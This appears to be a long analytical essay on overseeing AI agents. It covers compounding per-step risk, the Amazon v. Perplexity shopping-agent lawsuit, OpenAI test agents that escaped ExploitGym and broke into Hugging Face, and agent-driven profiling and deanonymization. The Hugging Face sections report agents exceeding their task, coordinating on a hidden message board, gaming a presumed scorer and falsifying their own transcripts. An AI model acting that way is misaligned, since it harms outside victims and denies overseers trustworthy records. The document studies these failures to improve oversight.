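### Two hundred small chances

An agent working alone still has many more opportunities to go wrong than a model that answers one question. Suppose it has a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking a rule at each step, independently of the other steps. The probability that it completes 200 steps without a violation is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one violation is about 63 per cent. If the Lisbon errand takes 20 steps, the chance is about 10 per cent.

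Single-step tests can easily miss a risk of this size. A tester who tried 100 separate steps would have a 61 per cent chance of seeing no violation. To bring the risk for the 200-step task down to 5 per cent, the developer would have to cut the risk per step to about 0.026 per cent, roughly a twentieth of what it was.

Real steps are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure could be much lower or higher than 63 per cent even if the average stays at 0.5 per cent per step. If one task in 200 had a violation at every step and the others had none, only 0.5 per cent of tasks would contain a violation. If instead each task contained exactly one obstacle that the agent always got past by breaking a rule, every task would contain a violation.

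AISI's results look more clustered. If Mythos 5's 17 actions had been spread at random across its 43 runs, they would have occurred in about 14 of them, but they occurred in only nine. AISI attributes most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The carry-over in Vaid's conversations also suggests clustering, since an agent that has cheated once may be more likely to cheat again. Clustering means that fewer tasks go wrong, but the failures may be severe.

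The risk might also grow during a task, as the agent gathers more material or runs out of permitted options. A rate measured on short tests would then be too low for long tasks. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), which tested thirteen models on long tasks with tools, found that unsafe failures accumulated as the tasks went on. A test that stops after a few turns will therefore miss some failures. The finding does not settle whether later steps are more dangerous, because failures would also accumulate if the risk at each step were constant.

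### If developers test agents as agents

One reply to all this is that developers ran the wrong tests. Chat tests do not cover tool use and tests of a single agent do not cover teams, so developers should test the whole agent, with its tools, over long tasks and alongside other agents. I expect most people who run such tests would agree, and the evidence largely supports them. Researchers know about the gap between chat and tool use only because they tested both. AISI discovered its agents' behaviour in an agent test, and Vaid recommends that evaluators let agents see other agents' graded work.

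Better tests could also lead to better training. In a small pilot, *Before Retrieval Begins* found that training a model to refuse in text also made it less likely to start harmful tool calls for three combinations of model and training method, but the effect did not carry over cleanly to every model.

Even a good agent test can miss rare events. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any of 84 cases, but that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5 per cent, which would mean a lot of cheating by an agent with millions of users. Developers can run more tests, but they cannot try every combination of accounts and permissions that users will connect, and an agent like the Dot that Voorhees described acquires new ones as it works.

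A lack of realism is harder to fix. Imitation websites and simulated tools protect outsiders, but they are simpler than the real thing, and an agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. AISI gave its agents access to the real internet, which exposed real people to them, but it still could not establish when the agents understood that their actions were real, or how far they believed they were in a fictional scenario. It now plans tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test, so the test needs much of the same oversight as a working agent.

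Test results are also averages, so they can show how often agents like the Lisbon traveller's make mistakes, but not why hers bought the wrong ticket. A developer tests whether an agent follows the developer's rules and the user's instructions, but an online shop may have its own rules, and it may object to the agent logging in at all, however well the agent behaves.

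## Perplexity's shopping agent in Amazon accounts

Amazon does not want other companies' AI agents shopping in its customers' accounts. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity AI, a startup whose web browser includes an agent that shops for customers in their Amazon accounts when they ask. Customers had given the agent permission but Amazon had refused it, so the courts had to decide whose permission counted. In August 2026 a federal appeals court sided with Perplexity, at least for now, because it thought the customer was the one using Amazon's computers.

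### What Comet did in a customer's account

Perplexity released its Comet browser in 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, much like Google Chrome, and has an optional agent called the Assistant. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, describes how the Assistant shops. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the browser makes the requests to Amazon from the user's computer.

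A browser normally identifies itself to a website with a user-agent string, a short text that names the software. Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal the agent. Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a letter dated 31 October, accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome and told it to identify its agents openly.

Amazon wanted Perplexity's agent to identify itself. It also asked Perplexity to respect its right to limit what the agent did in private accounts, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025). Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of the site. Under those terms, Comet would have had to stay out of customers' accounts even if it identified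 itself.

Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that the company's AI products could not use the store. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* quotes Amazon's account of what happened next. On 19 August 2025 Amazon added a technical barrier to keep Comet out of private accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it. Amazon complained to the chief executive twice more in September. Perplexity disputes part of this account, and the courts have not settled whether the company knowingly changed the user-agent string after Amazon blocked the agent.

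The companies also described the privacy risk differently. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Perplexity said users' login details stay on their own devices. The trial judge found strong evidence that private account information reached Perplexity's servers. Both can be true, since a screenshot of a user's order history reveals private information without showing the password.

### The law against unauthorised access

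Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1980s federal law against hacking, and under a similar California law. The Act is mainly a criminal statute, but people and companies can also sue under it. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do, and obtained information as a result. It also had to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

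The Supreme Court read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. Although his reason was improper, the Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. It also defined access as entering a computer system or a part of one, such as a file or folder.

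IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* uses *Van Buren* to argue against Amazon. It reasons that if Perplexity's fault was that its agent broke Amazon's terms by not identifying itself, the dispute is about a contract, and breaking a contract is not hacking. This goes a little further than the Supreme Court, which left open whether a contract or a policy could close off part of a system. Amazon was also relying on more than its terms, because it had told Perplexity directly to stay out.

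A direct refusal had decided an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Power Ventures ran a website that collected people's contacts from several social networks, and it had promotional messages sent to its users' friends through Facebook. Power carried on after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter, and the court held it liable. The judges reasoned that a bank could ban a visitor who turned up with a shotgun, even if a customer had lent him the key to her safe deposit box. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) concludes that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users willingly shared their login details.

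On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She had earlier indicated that the decision was close. She found that Perplexity had probably entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Amazon met the $5,000 requirement partly by counting the hours its employees had spent building tools to detect and block Comet.

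Her order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems. It also required the company to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained that way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. She delayed the order for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit paused the order on 17 March, the day it would have taken effect.

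### Who was using Amazon's computers

Perplexity argued that the Assistant was simply a means for customers to use their own accounts, a view that would let an agent access anything its user may access. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card number at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed the store. Perplexity also said that software has no intent of its own, so any intent belonged to the user.

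Amazon replied that Safari does not decide what to click. Perplexity had said that the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper", and Perplexity's servers sent it instructions at each step. Amazon therefore thought Perplexity was responsible for those steps, much as Power had been responsible for the messages.

At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested the case could be seen as one where "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a Reuters report on Stockopedia.

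Amazon described more accurately how an agent works. When a customer asks for running shoes under $100, the agent chooses which results to open and which seller to trust, while autofill makes no such choices. But the question under the Act is who accessed the computer, and on 4 August the Ninth Circuit held that this was probably the customer.

Smith, writing for the court, started from the wording of the Act, which punishes "whoever" gains access. The Assistant is a tool, not a person, so the question was who had used it to gain access. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but its servers never contacted Amazon's directly. Smith decided that this alone did not amount to entering Amazon's computers. The California claim failed for the same reason.

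The court did not overrule *Power Ventures*. Smith pointed out that the judges in that case had assumed Power accessed Facebook and had mostly analyzed whether it had permission. A platform can still withdraw another company's permission, but it must now show that the company itself accessed its systems. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, prefers this ruling to Chesney's order, which he had called "shockingly poor", though he notes that some people had hoped the court would abandon *Power Ventures*.

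Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in favour of the defendant. If Perplexity had broken the Act, its customers might have committed a crime by helping. Smith thought Congress was unlikely to have wanted that for people who asked a browser to shop for them. This argument is the most persuasive part of the opinion because it does not depend on how the software was built.

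The argument about servers is weaker for that reason. Comet's requests reach Amazon from the customer's computer, but many agents run on the developer's machines. The Dot that Voorhees described, for example, had its own virtual computer in the cloud. If it bought the same shoes for the same customer, a computer run by OpenAI would contact the shop, and a court might well decide that OpenAI had gained access. Smith expressly left open whether a developer could control an agent so closely that the developer was the one gaining access.

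Developers therefore have a legal reason to run shopping agents on customers' own devices. Those agents are probably also harder for a shop to recognise, because their requests come from the same device and internet connection as the customer's usual visits.

The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, expects courts to look more closely at what agent developers do for their users. He recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software, but RMG relayed their requests through its own internet addresses to make them harder to block. He wonders whether the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would have left Ticketmaster with a claim only against the brokers.

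### Amazon turns to its terms

Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had previously considered how the Act applies to AI agents. But the decision is narrow. It concerned a temporary order and the evidence so far, and Smith said it did not settle whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws.

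On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September, so the injunction remains lifted while the case continues in the trial court.

Smith had noted in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with customers. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon soon took up this suggestion, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the contradiction concerns whether those servers contact Amazon, it would undermine the main factual basis of the August ruling.

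Amazon had also begun to block Muse, Meta's new personal agent, the evening before. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a popup message that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions they had agreed to. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the store from Muse. Meta declined, according to Constantin.

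Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse keeps them in secure storage and can use them without seeing them. This arrangement addresses the risk of the model revealing a password, but not Amazon's objection to another company holding its customers' passwords at all.

The popup is a more direct remedy than a lawsuit, and it shows that Amazon can sometimes recognise an agent that does not identify itself. But by Amazon's account, its barrier against Comet lasted less than a day. A shop that relies on detection has to keep up with updates to every agent.

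Contract law also shifts the risk to the customer. IAPP points out that Amazon's rules on agents are addressed to customers who use or allow them, not to companies like Perplexity. The Lisbon traveller would have to check the terms of the airline, the hotel and every comparison site before sending her agent out, and almost nobody will do this. Goldman worries that people could accidentally incur serious legal liability if more websites adopt such terms. But he also asks why the law should not support a refusal as clear as Amazon's, and he sees no easy answer.

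### Permission from several parties

An agent needs permission from the customer whose account it uses and from the shop that runs the site. A model that only answers questions needs neither, because it never touches the shop's computers. The agent's developer also sets limits on it.

Refusal tests would not detect a conflict between these permissions, because buying shoes is a harmless request. To detect one, a tester would need to know what each website permits and find out whether the agent checked the website's rules.

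The records are divided too, as they were on the Lisbon errand. Perplexity has the screenshots it received and the instructions it sent, for as long as it keeps them. Amazon has a list of requests from a customer's browser, but can't tell from it which ones the agent chose. If the agent buys the wrong shoes, Perplexity's records might explain the mistake, but Amazon can't see them unless Perplexity agrees or a court orders it.

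If agents identified themselves, as Amazon demands, a shop could spot a pattern of errors in their orders and warn the developer, or ask the customer to confirm a large purchase. A user-agent string would be a start, but any program can send Chrome's, so it works only if developers are honest.

Smith noted that the string would let Amazon block the Assistant, which gives Perplexity an obvious reason to leave it out. An agent that identifies itself currently risks being blocked from stores where a disguised agent could shop.

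Amazon also has commercial reasons to turn agents away. It is developing its own shopping tools, including an assistant called Rufus, and Perplexity accused it of caring more about showing people advertisements. Constantin reports that one of Amazon's complaints about Muse is that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages.

Amazon had little evidence of harm to customers when the Ninth Circuit reviewed the case. It argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but the judges considered this too abstract. Amazon also cited security risks, but Perplexity said that Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce them. Only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon.

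A better approach would separate identification from exclusion. A rule could require every agent to identify itself and limit the reasons a large shop may give for refusing agents that do. Amazon would get the information it needs to investigate mistakes, and Perplexity would have less reason to hide its agent. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act contains no such rule. A court applying the Act can decide whether a company accessed a computer system without permission, but cannot set conditions for agents in general.

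The focus on entry resembles Scalia's reasoning in *Jones*, where the case was decided by the fact that investigators attached a GPS device to a car, regardless of what they learned from it. The property question was clear in *Jones* because nobody with a right to the car had given the investigators permission. With an Amazon account, the customer holds the password and Amazon owns the servers, so proving that someone entered does not establish which of them was entitled to allow it. Whether the law treats the customer or Perplexity as the visitor, Perplexity's servers also receive screenshots of private account pages, and a rule about who entered does not limit how long Perplexity may keep them.

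## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the intruder but could not tell whose it was, and OpenAI did not know where its agents had been. Nine days after the intrusion began, the two companies realised they were investigating the same event.

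OpenAI intended each agent to work alone on a problem from ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. The agents got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face by exploiting software flaws and using login details that people had accidentally published. Several people at OpenAI had seen warning signs beforehand.

### What Hugging Face could tell from its own logs

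Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, shows how much the victim of an agent's intrusion can learn on its own. The company's AI-assisted alert system had flagged the intrusion, and the company had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. From this log, it reconstructed the sequence of events, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and concluded that an autonomous system had run the whole campaign. It found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

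Hugging Face could not tell which model powered the agents. It suspected either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a downloadable model without safeguards, and it reported the matter to law enforcement. Its log, like the single camera in *Green*, recorded one place in detail and nothing outside it. The log did not contain the agents' instructions or reasoning, so Hugging Face could not know that nobody had ordered an attack. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's later technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously as it mapped what it could do.

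Hugging Face first sent the log to commercial models for analysis, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. A defender's request looks much like an attacker's when judged only by its text. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could download and run on its own computers, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) could still attribute the breach only to an unnamed agent framework.

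### Ten weeks of signs at OpenAI

OpenAI had far more information than Hugging Face, but that information was spread among people who did not combine it. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal service | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has disclosed |
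| Late May | Agents exchange messages there and reach the internet | One internal team |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the messages, and they judge that the run need not stop | On-call responders |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have compromised the service | The security team, whose leaders do not know about the messages |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | The staff running them |
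| 8 July | Agents start exchanging messages again | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has disclosed |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which does not know whose agents they are |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The public |
| 19 July | A new alert reveals the agents' activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI's security team, which sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The companies compare what they have found | Both companies |

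The first message came from an ordinary training task, not a hacking test. OpenAI had accidentally given an agent a problem that depended on a file it could not reach. The agent guessed that another agent might have the file, so it left a note on the service that supplied software packages to all of them: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began to write their own. OpenAI had given them a shared login for the service, so they could leave notes without breaking into anything.

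In late May an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board, and also saw some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected unusual network activity. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and realised that agents were using the service to leave messages and to reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

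This decision is the hardest to defend in the whole history. The responders knew that agents meant to be isolated were communicating, and stopping a test run does little harm compared with an intrusion. They may have thought that odd behaviour was normal in a test of hacking skills, but OpenAI has not explained their reasoning. It concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

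By 4 July the agents had overloaded the service so much that it stopped working. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control and created an account of their own. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages as a side effect. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling this incident did not know about the message board, even though one team had seen it in May and others had identified it eight days earlier.

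The security team had therefore repaired a compromised service but not addressed the agents' habit of using it to communicate. While the earlier message board was running, OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the later attack. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the following afternoon the agents had found another way to leave each other messages.

### Matching two sets of records

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert about suspicious use of the package service. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

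Investigators then examined a storage account that the agents had used at a third company. They found login credentials for Hugging Face there and asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion. This was how OpenAI found out that it was responsible for the intrusion, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

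The credentials alone were not conclusive, because two unrelated intruders can obtain the same login. But in its investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server, which pointed to OpenAI in particular, and the same storage account at the third company, which connected the activity on both sides.

Without an identifier designed for tracing agents, OpenAI and Hugging Face had to match their records using these clues, which the agents happened to carry or leave behind. The companies compared them only because OpenAI asked about the credentials. If the agents had deleted the files in the storage account, the companies might have taken much longer to make the connection.

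The public learned the story in stages. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible, but did not mention the messages in May or the earlier alerts. Three days later, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for a fuller account, including from Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI described the May messages and the July outage at a security conference in early August. The timeline Willison compiled from that talk does not include the team's sighting in late May or the alert of 27 June, both of which are in OpenAI's August report.

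### Six days with the transcripts

OpenAI invited two outside organisations to study the agents' behaviour: METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board.

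About 1,200 agents had used that board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model customers can use, but its filters against cyber misuse were switched off for these agents.

Most of the agents on the board were stuck. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 problems had never been solved by any of its models, and 93 per cent of the problems discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving anything. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the scorer.

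OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn about a scorer that did not exist.

This finding corrects OpenAI's first public account that the models had broken in to get the test solutions. METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 in solutions or other agents' records. The numbers are rough because an AI model sorted the agents by motive and the researchers did not have time to check its work closely.

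Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this in its reasoning but continued because its own problem was impossible and it saw "peers doing it". Seeing a teammate's cheat accepted had a similar effect on Vaid's agents. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. A few held back from particular steps. One proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into helping). METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

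The group's work also outlasted individual runs. An agent that was running out of budget passed its notes to a newcomer with the same problem, and the newcomer then gave other agents hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to this newcomer. Other agents deliberately risked failing their own problem to learn something useful for the rest. Anyone who looked only at the actions in one of those runs would have seen no obvious reason for the agent to take that risk.

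METR's researchers had the same difficulty when they started from individual runs. For their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected for signs of the intrusion. They tried to trace 15 messages about the attack and could find the author of only three. A more careful search by OpenAI found six.

For the third visit, OpenAI added every transcript it could find from agents that had used the board during the attack. The researchers could then trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and match six more to an agent. Even people who knew what they were looking for had missed most of the attack until they used the shared board to decide which runs to read.

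### Falsified transcripts

The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, so they tried to falsify them. By 11 July they could make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found false entries of some kind in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. The false entries were all small tests and easy to spot. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST".

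The agents also aimed to erase earlier evidence of cheating, but METR saw no sign that they had succeeded by 13 July. Their deception seemed directed much more at the automatic scorer than at people. They did not try to disguise their written reasoning, which often described the deception openly, so a reader of the full transcript had a good chance of noticing it.

The true share is probably above 7 per cent. METR's first search for deception missed all the false entries, and a later one missed at least one known case. More skilful falsification would also be harder to find. The researchers think that if agents had managed anything ambitious, they would have found some intermediate attempts too. That argument is reasonable, but it cannot rule out the possibility.

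OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see, but METR found altered output in the transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a separate log, but OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy. The two reports came out on the same day, and METR had not seen OpenAI's beforehand.

This matters for any oversight that relies on trajectories. If the Lisbon agent could write false entries in its own record, the traveller couldn't rely on that record or the agent's final report to find out what it had done.

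### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI had considerable influence over the investigation. It set the period under review, from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the report. It let METR quote thirty passages of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. It commented on drafts, and METR changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

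METR acknowledges another conflict of interest, which is that it depends on good relations with AI companies. It worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and it says these concerns affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions. It stands by its conclusions, and says OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where the report notes it.

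The results give some reason to trust it. METR published a finding about falsified records that is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account. OpenAI also invited the researchers back twice and gave them much more complete data when they complained about gaps.

The narrow scope is a bigger problem than the redactions. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat, and almost all their material dated from 7 July or later. They could describe what the agents did in detail, but did not examine why staff let the run continue on 27 June or why testing resumed ten days later. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its findings, but the public still has only OpenAI's account of those decisions.

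There was also too much material for three people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. The same model had powered about 5 per cent of the agents being investigated. It made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to say plainly that an agent had been deceptive in submitting malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description.

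METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled it on purpose. It also could not test the main research model, which OpenAI had shut down. But people could not have read this much text in six days, so the realistic alternative was a much shallower investigation.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's main defence is that the agents were running without the protections its customers' agents have. It had switched off the filters that block dangerous requests to measure the most its models could do. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. In later preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions cut a model's tendency to compromise systems outside its task by more than a hundredfold.

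OpenAI also ran its auto-review system on some transcripts from the incident. In this system, a second model checks any action that needs special permission before the agent carries it out. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested.

Both results are encouraging for a customer with one agent but harder to apply to a large group. A hundredfold reduction applied evenly to the 700 attackers would have left seven, and a single agent had found the Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the others. The actual effect could be much larger than this suggests, since many agents joined because others were already there, and seven might never have formed a group. It could also be smaller, because one agent's success can spread to every agent that reads about it. OpenAI does not say which model it tested or whether the agents in its experiments could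 communicate.

The auto-review result is the stronger part of the reply, because auto-review can stop an action before it does harm. The agents needed many steps to get into Hugging Face, and blocking a few of those steps could have stopped the intrusion. But the agents could leave messages for each other using the ordinary permissions they had for installing software, so a reviewer that checks only requests for special permission might have missed the message board entirely as it grew.

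The defence also does little for outsiders harmed by a test. Developers will keep switching off some safeguards to find out what their models can do, so Hugging Face cannot rely on those safeguards next time. The habit of leaving messages began in training, on tasks about a spreadsheet and a protein database, which a filter against hacking requests would not be expected to block.

The incident only partly shows a failure of oversight built around single runs. The agents discussed what they were doing so openly that reading almost any one run would have revealed that something was badly wrong. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but in July it was using such monitoring mainly for internal coding work and not for research tests. Nobody was reading the transcripts at the time, though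 OpenAI was later able to reconstruct the attack from them, much as the police reconstructed Carpenter's movements.

Reading runs one at a time would still not have shown that 1,200 agents had become a connected group, or that rebuilding the service had only moved their conversation elsewhere. Someone had to look at the service they shared to see that. Responders looked at it on 27 June, but the run continued. Better monitoring of single runs or of groups would not have helped if staff had made the same decision about the next alert.

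OpenAI's most useful reform may therefore be making staff justify continuing an activity after a severe alert. If they receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds. The 30-minute rule would probably have stopped the June run if OpenAI had classed that alert as severe.

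### Three organisations and 44 incidents

Anthropic has disclosed that its agents also gained access to three outside organisations, and the European Commission has questioned both Anthropic and OpenAI. Like OpenAI's models, AISI's agents improvised a way to communicate by leaving messages for one another.

The number of organisations affected is a poor guide to which company had the more serious failure, because each organisation counts the same regardless of what the agents did there. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on four other services, but in two of those cases they only read information.

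METR's list of 44 incidents has a similar limitation as a measure of how often agents misbehave, because it can include only incidents that somebody has noticed, traced to an agent and made public. It does help to show that the Hugging Face intrusion was not an isolated event.

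## Agents that compile information about people

An agent can piece together information about people from the traces they leave, often without breaking into anything. Suppose a burglar wants to know when the Lisbon traveller's house will be empty. The conference programme gives the date of her talk, a running club's results give her village, and a building permit gives her street address. Her husband has posted online that he is going to Portugal with her. Anyone may read all four pages, and an agent that found them could work out when the house will be empty, although no single page gives that information.

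Here the agent is the surveillance device, and oversight has to protect someone who isn't using it and may never learn that it ran.

### From a name to a profile

A static model can use only what it learned in training and what the user pastes into the conversation, whereas an agent can search for more. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent to measure how much a stranger could learn about someone. It started with a person's name and main affiliation, wrote search queries, and scored each result for how relevant, new and promising it looked. It read the best pages, checked that they concerned the right person, and added, corrected or deleted entries in a running list of facts. Then it drew conclusions from the whole list and wrote new queries to fill the gaps. For example, if the list showed that someone had studied computer science, the agent might look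 for an account on the programming site GitHub.

The researchers tested the agent on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. The version built on Gemini 2.5 Pro found about 96 facts per person for under $3, and 93 per cent were correct. Human experts found about 15 facts per person, all correct. The agent took 21 minutes and the experts took 18. Without web search, models found almost nothing. DeepSeek V3 produced about three claims per person, all of them wrong.

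At the $50 an hour that Bankston and Soltani used for an FBI agent, the experts' 18 minutes would cost about $15, or a dollar per fact. The software's facts cost about three cents each. This roughly thirtyfold drop exceeds Bankston and Soltani's tenfold threshold for a privacy violation, although the cost per person falls only to about a fifth. Cost per fact seems the better measure, because getting 96 facts from human experts would mean paying for much more of their time.

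The researchers chose academics as close to a worst case because academics publish a lot about themselves. In a second test, on 30 volunteers with more varied backgrounds, a version of the agent built on GPT-4.1 still found about 68 facts per person, and the volunteers confirmed 92 per cent of them. One volunteer had posted from cafés near work, from a second city at weekends and from expensive restaurants in both. The agent worked out the volunteer's weekly commute, where the family home was and roughly how wealthy the volunteer was. No single post was sensitive, but together they revealed private details, as the mosaic theory describes.

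An accuracy of 93 per cent also means about seven false facts per person, whereas the human experts made no mistakes. An employer or police officer who relied on the profile would not know which facts were false.

### Putting names to anonymous accounts

An agent can also start with anonymous writing and look for the author. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and usernames, and asked an agent with web search to identify the person.

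The agent correctly named 226 of the 338, a recall of 67 per cent. It named the wrong person 25 times and mostly declined to guess in the remaining cases, so 90 per cent of the names it gave were right (its precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name, counting the failures.

Recall would probably be lower for people who are trying to hide, since these users had linked their accounts to their real names. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, recall ranged from 25 to 52 per cent. The researchers expect precision to fall less, because a cautious agent can decline to answer when the evidence is weak. Even so, 25 people would have been blamed for somebody else's posts.

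A second experiment shows that models don't need to be agents to match people's profiles across sites if someone writes a program that feeds them the profiles. Lermen and colleagues wrote a fixed program that summarised profiles, shortlisted similar ones and asked models to pick and check the best match. They used it to match 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 99 per cent precision it found 45 per cent of the matches, while an older statistical method found 0.1 per cent.

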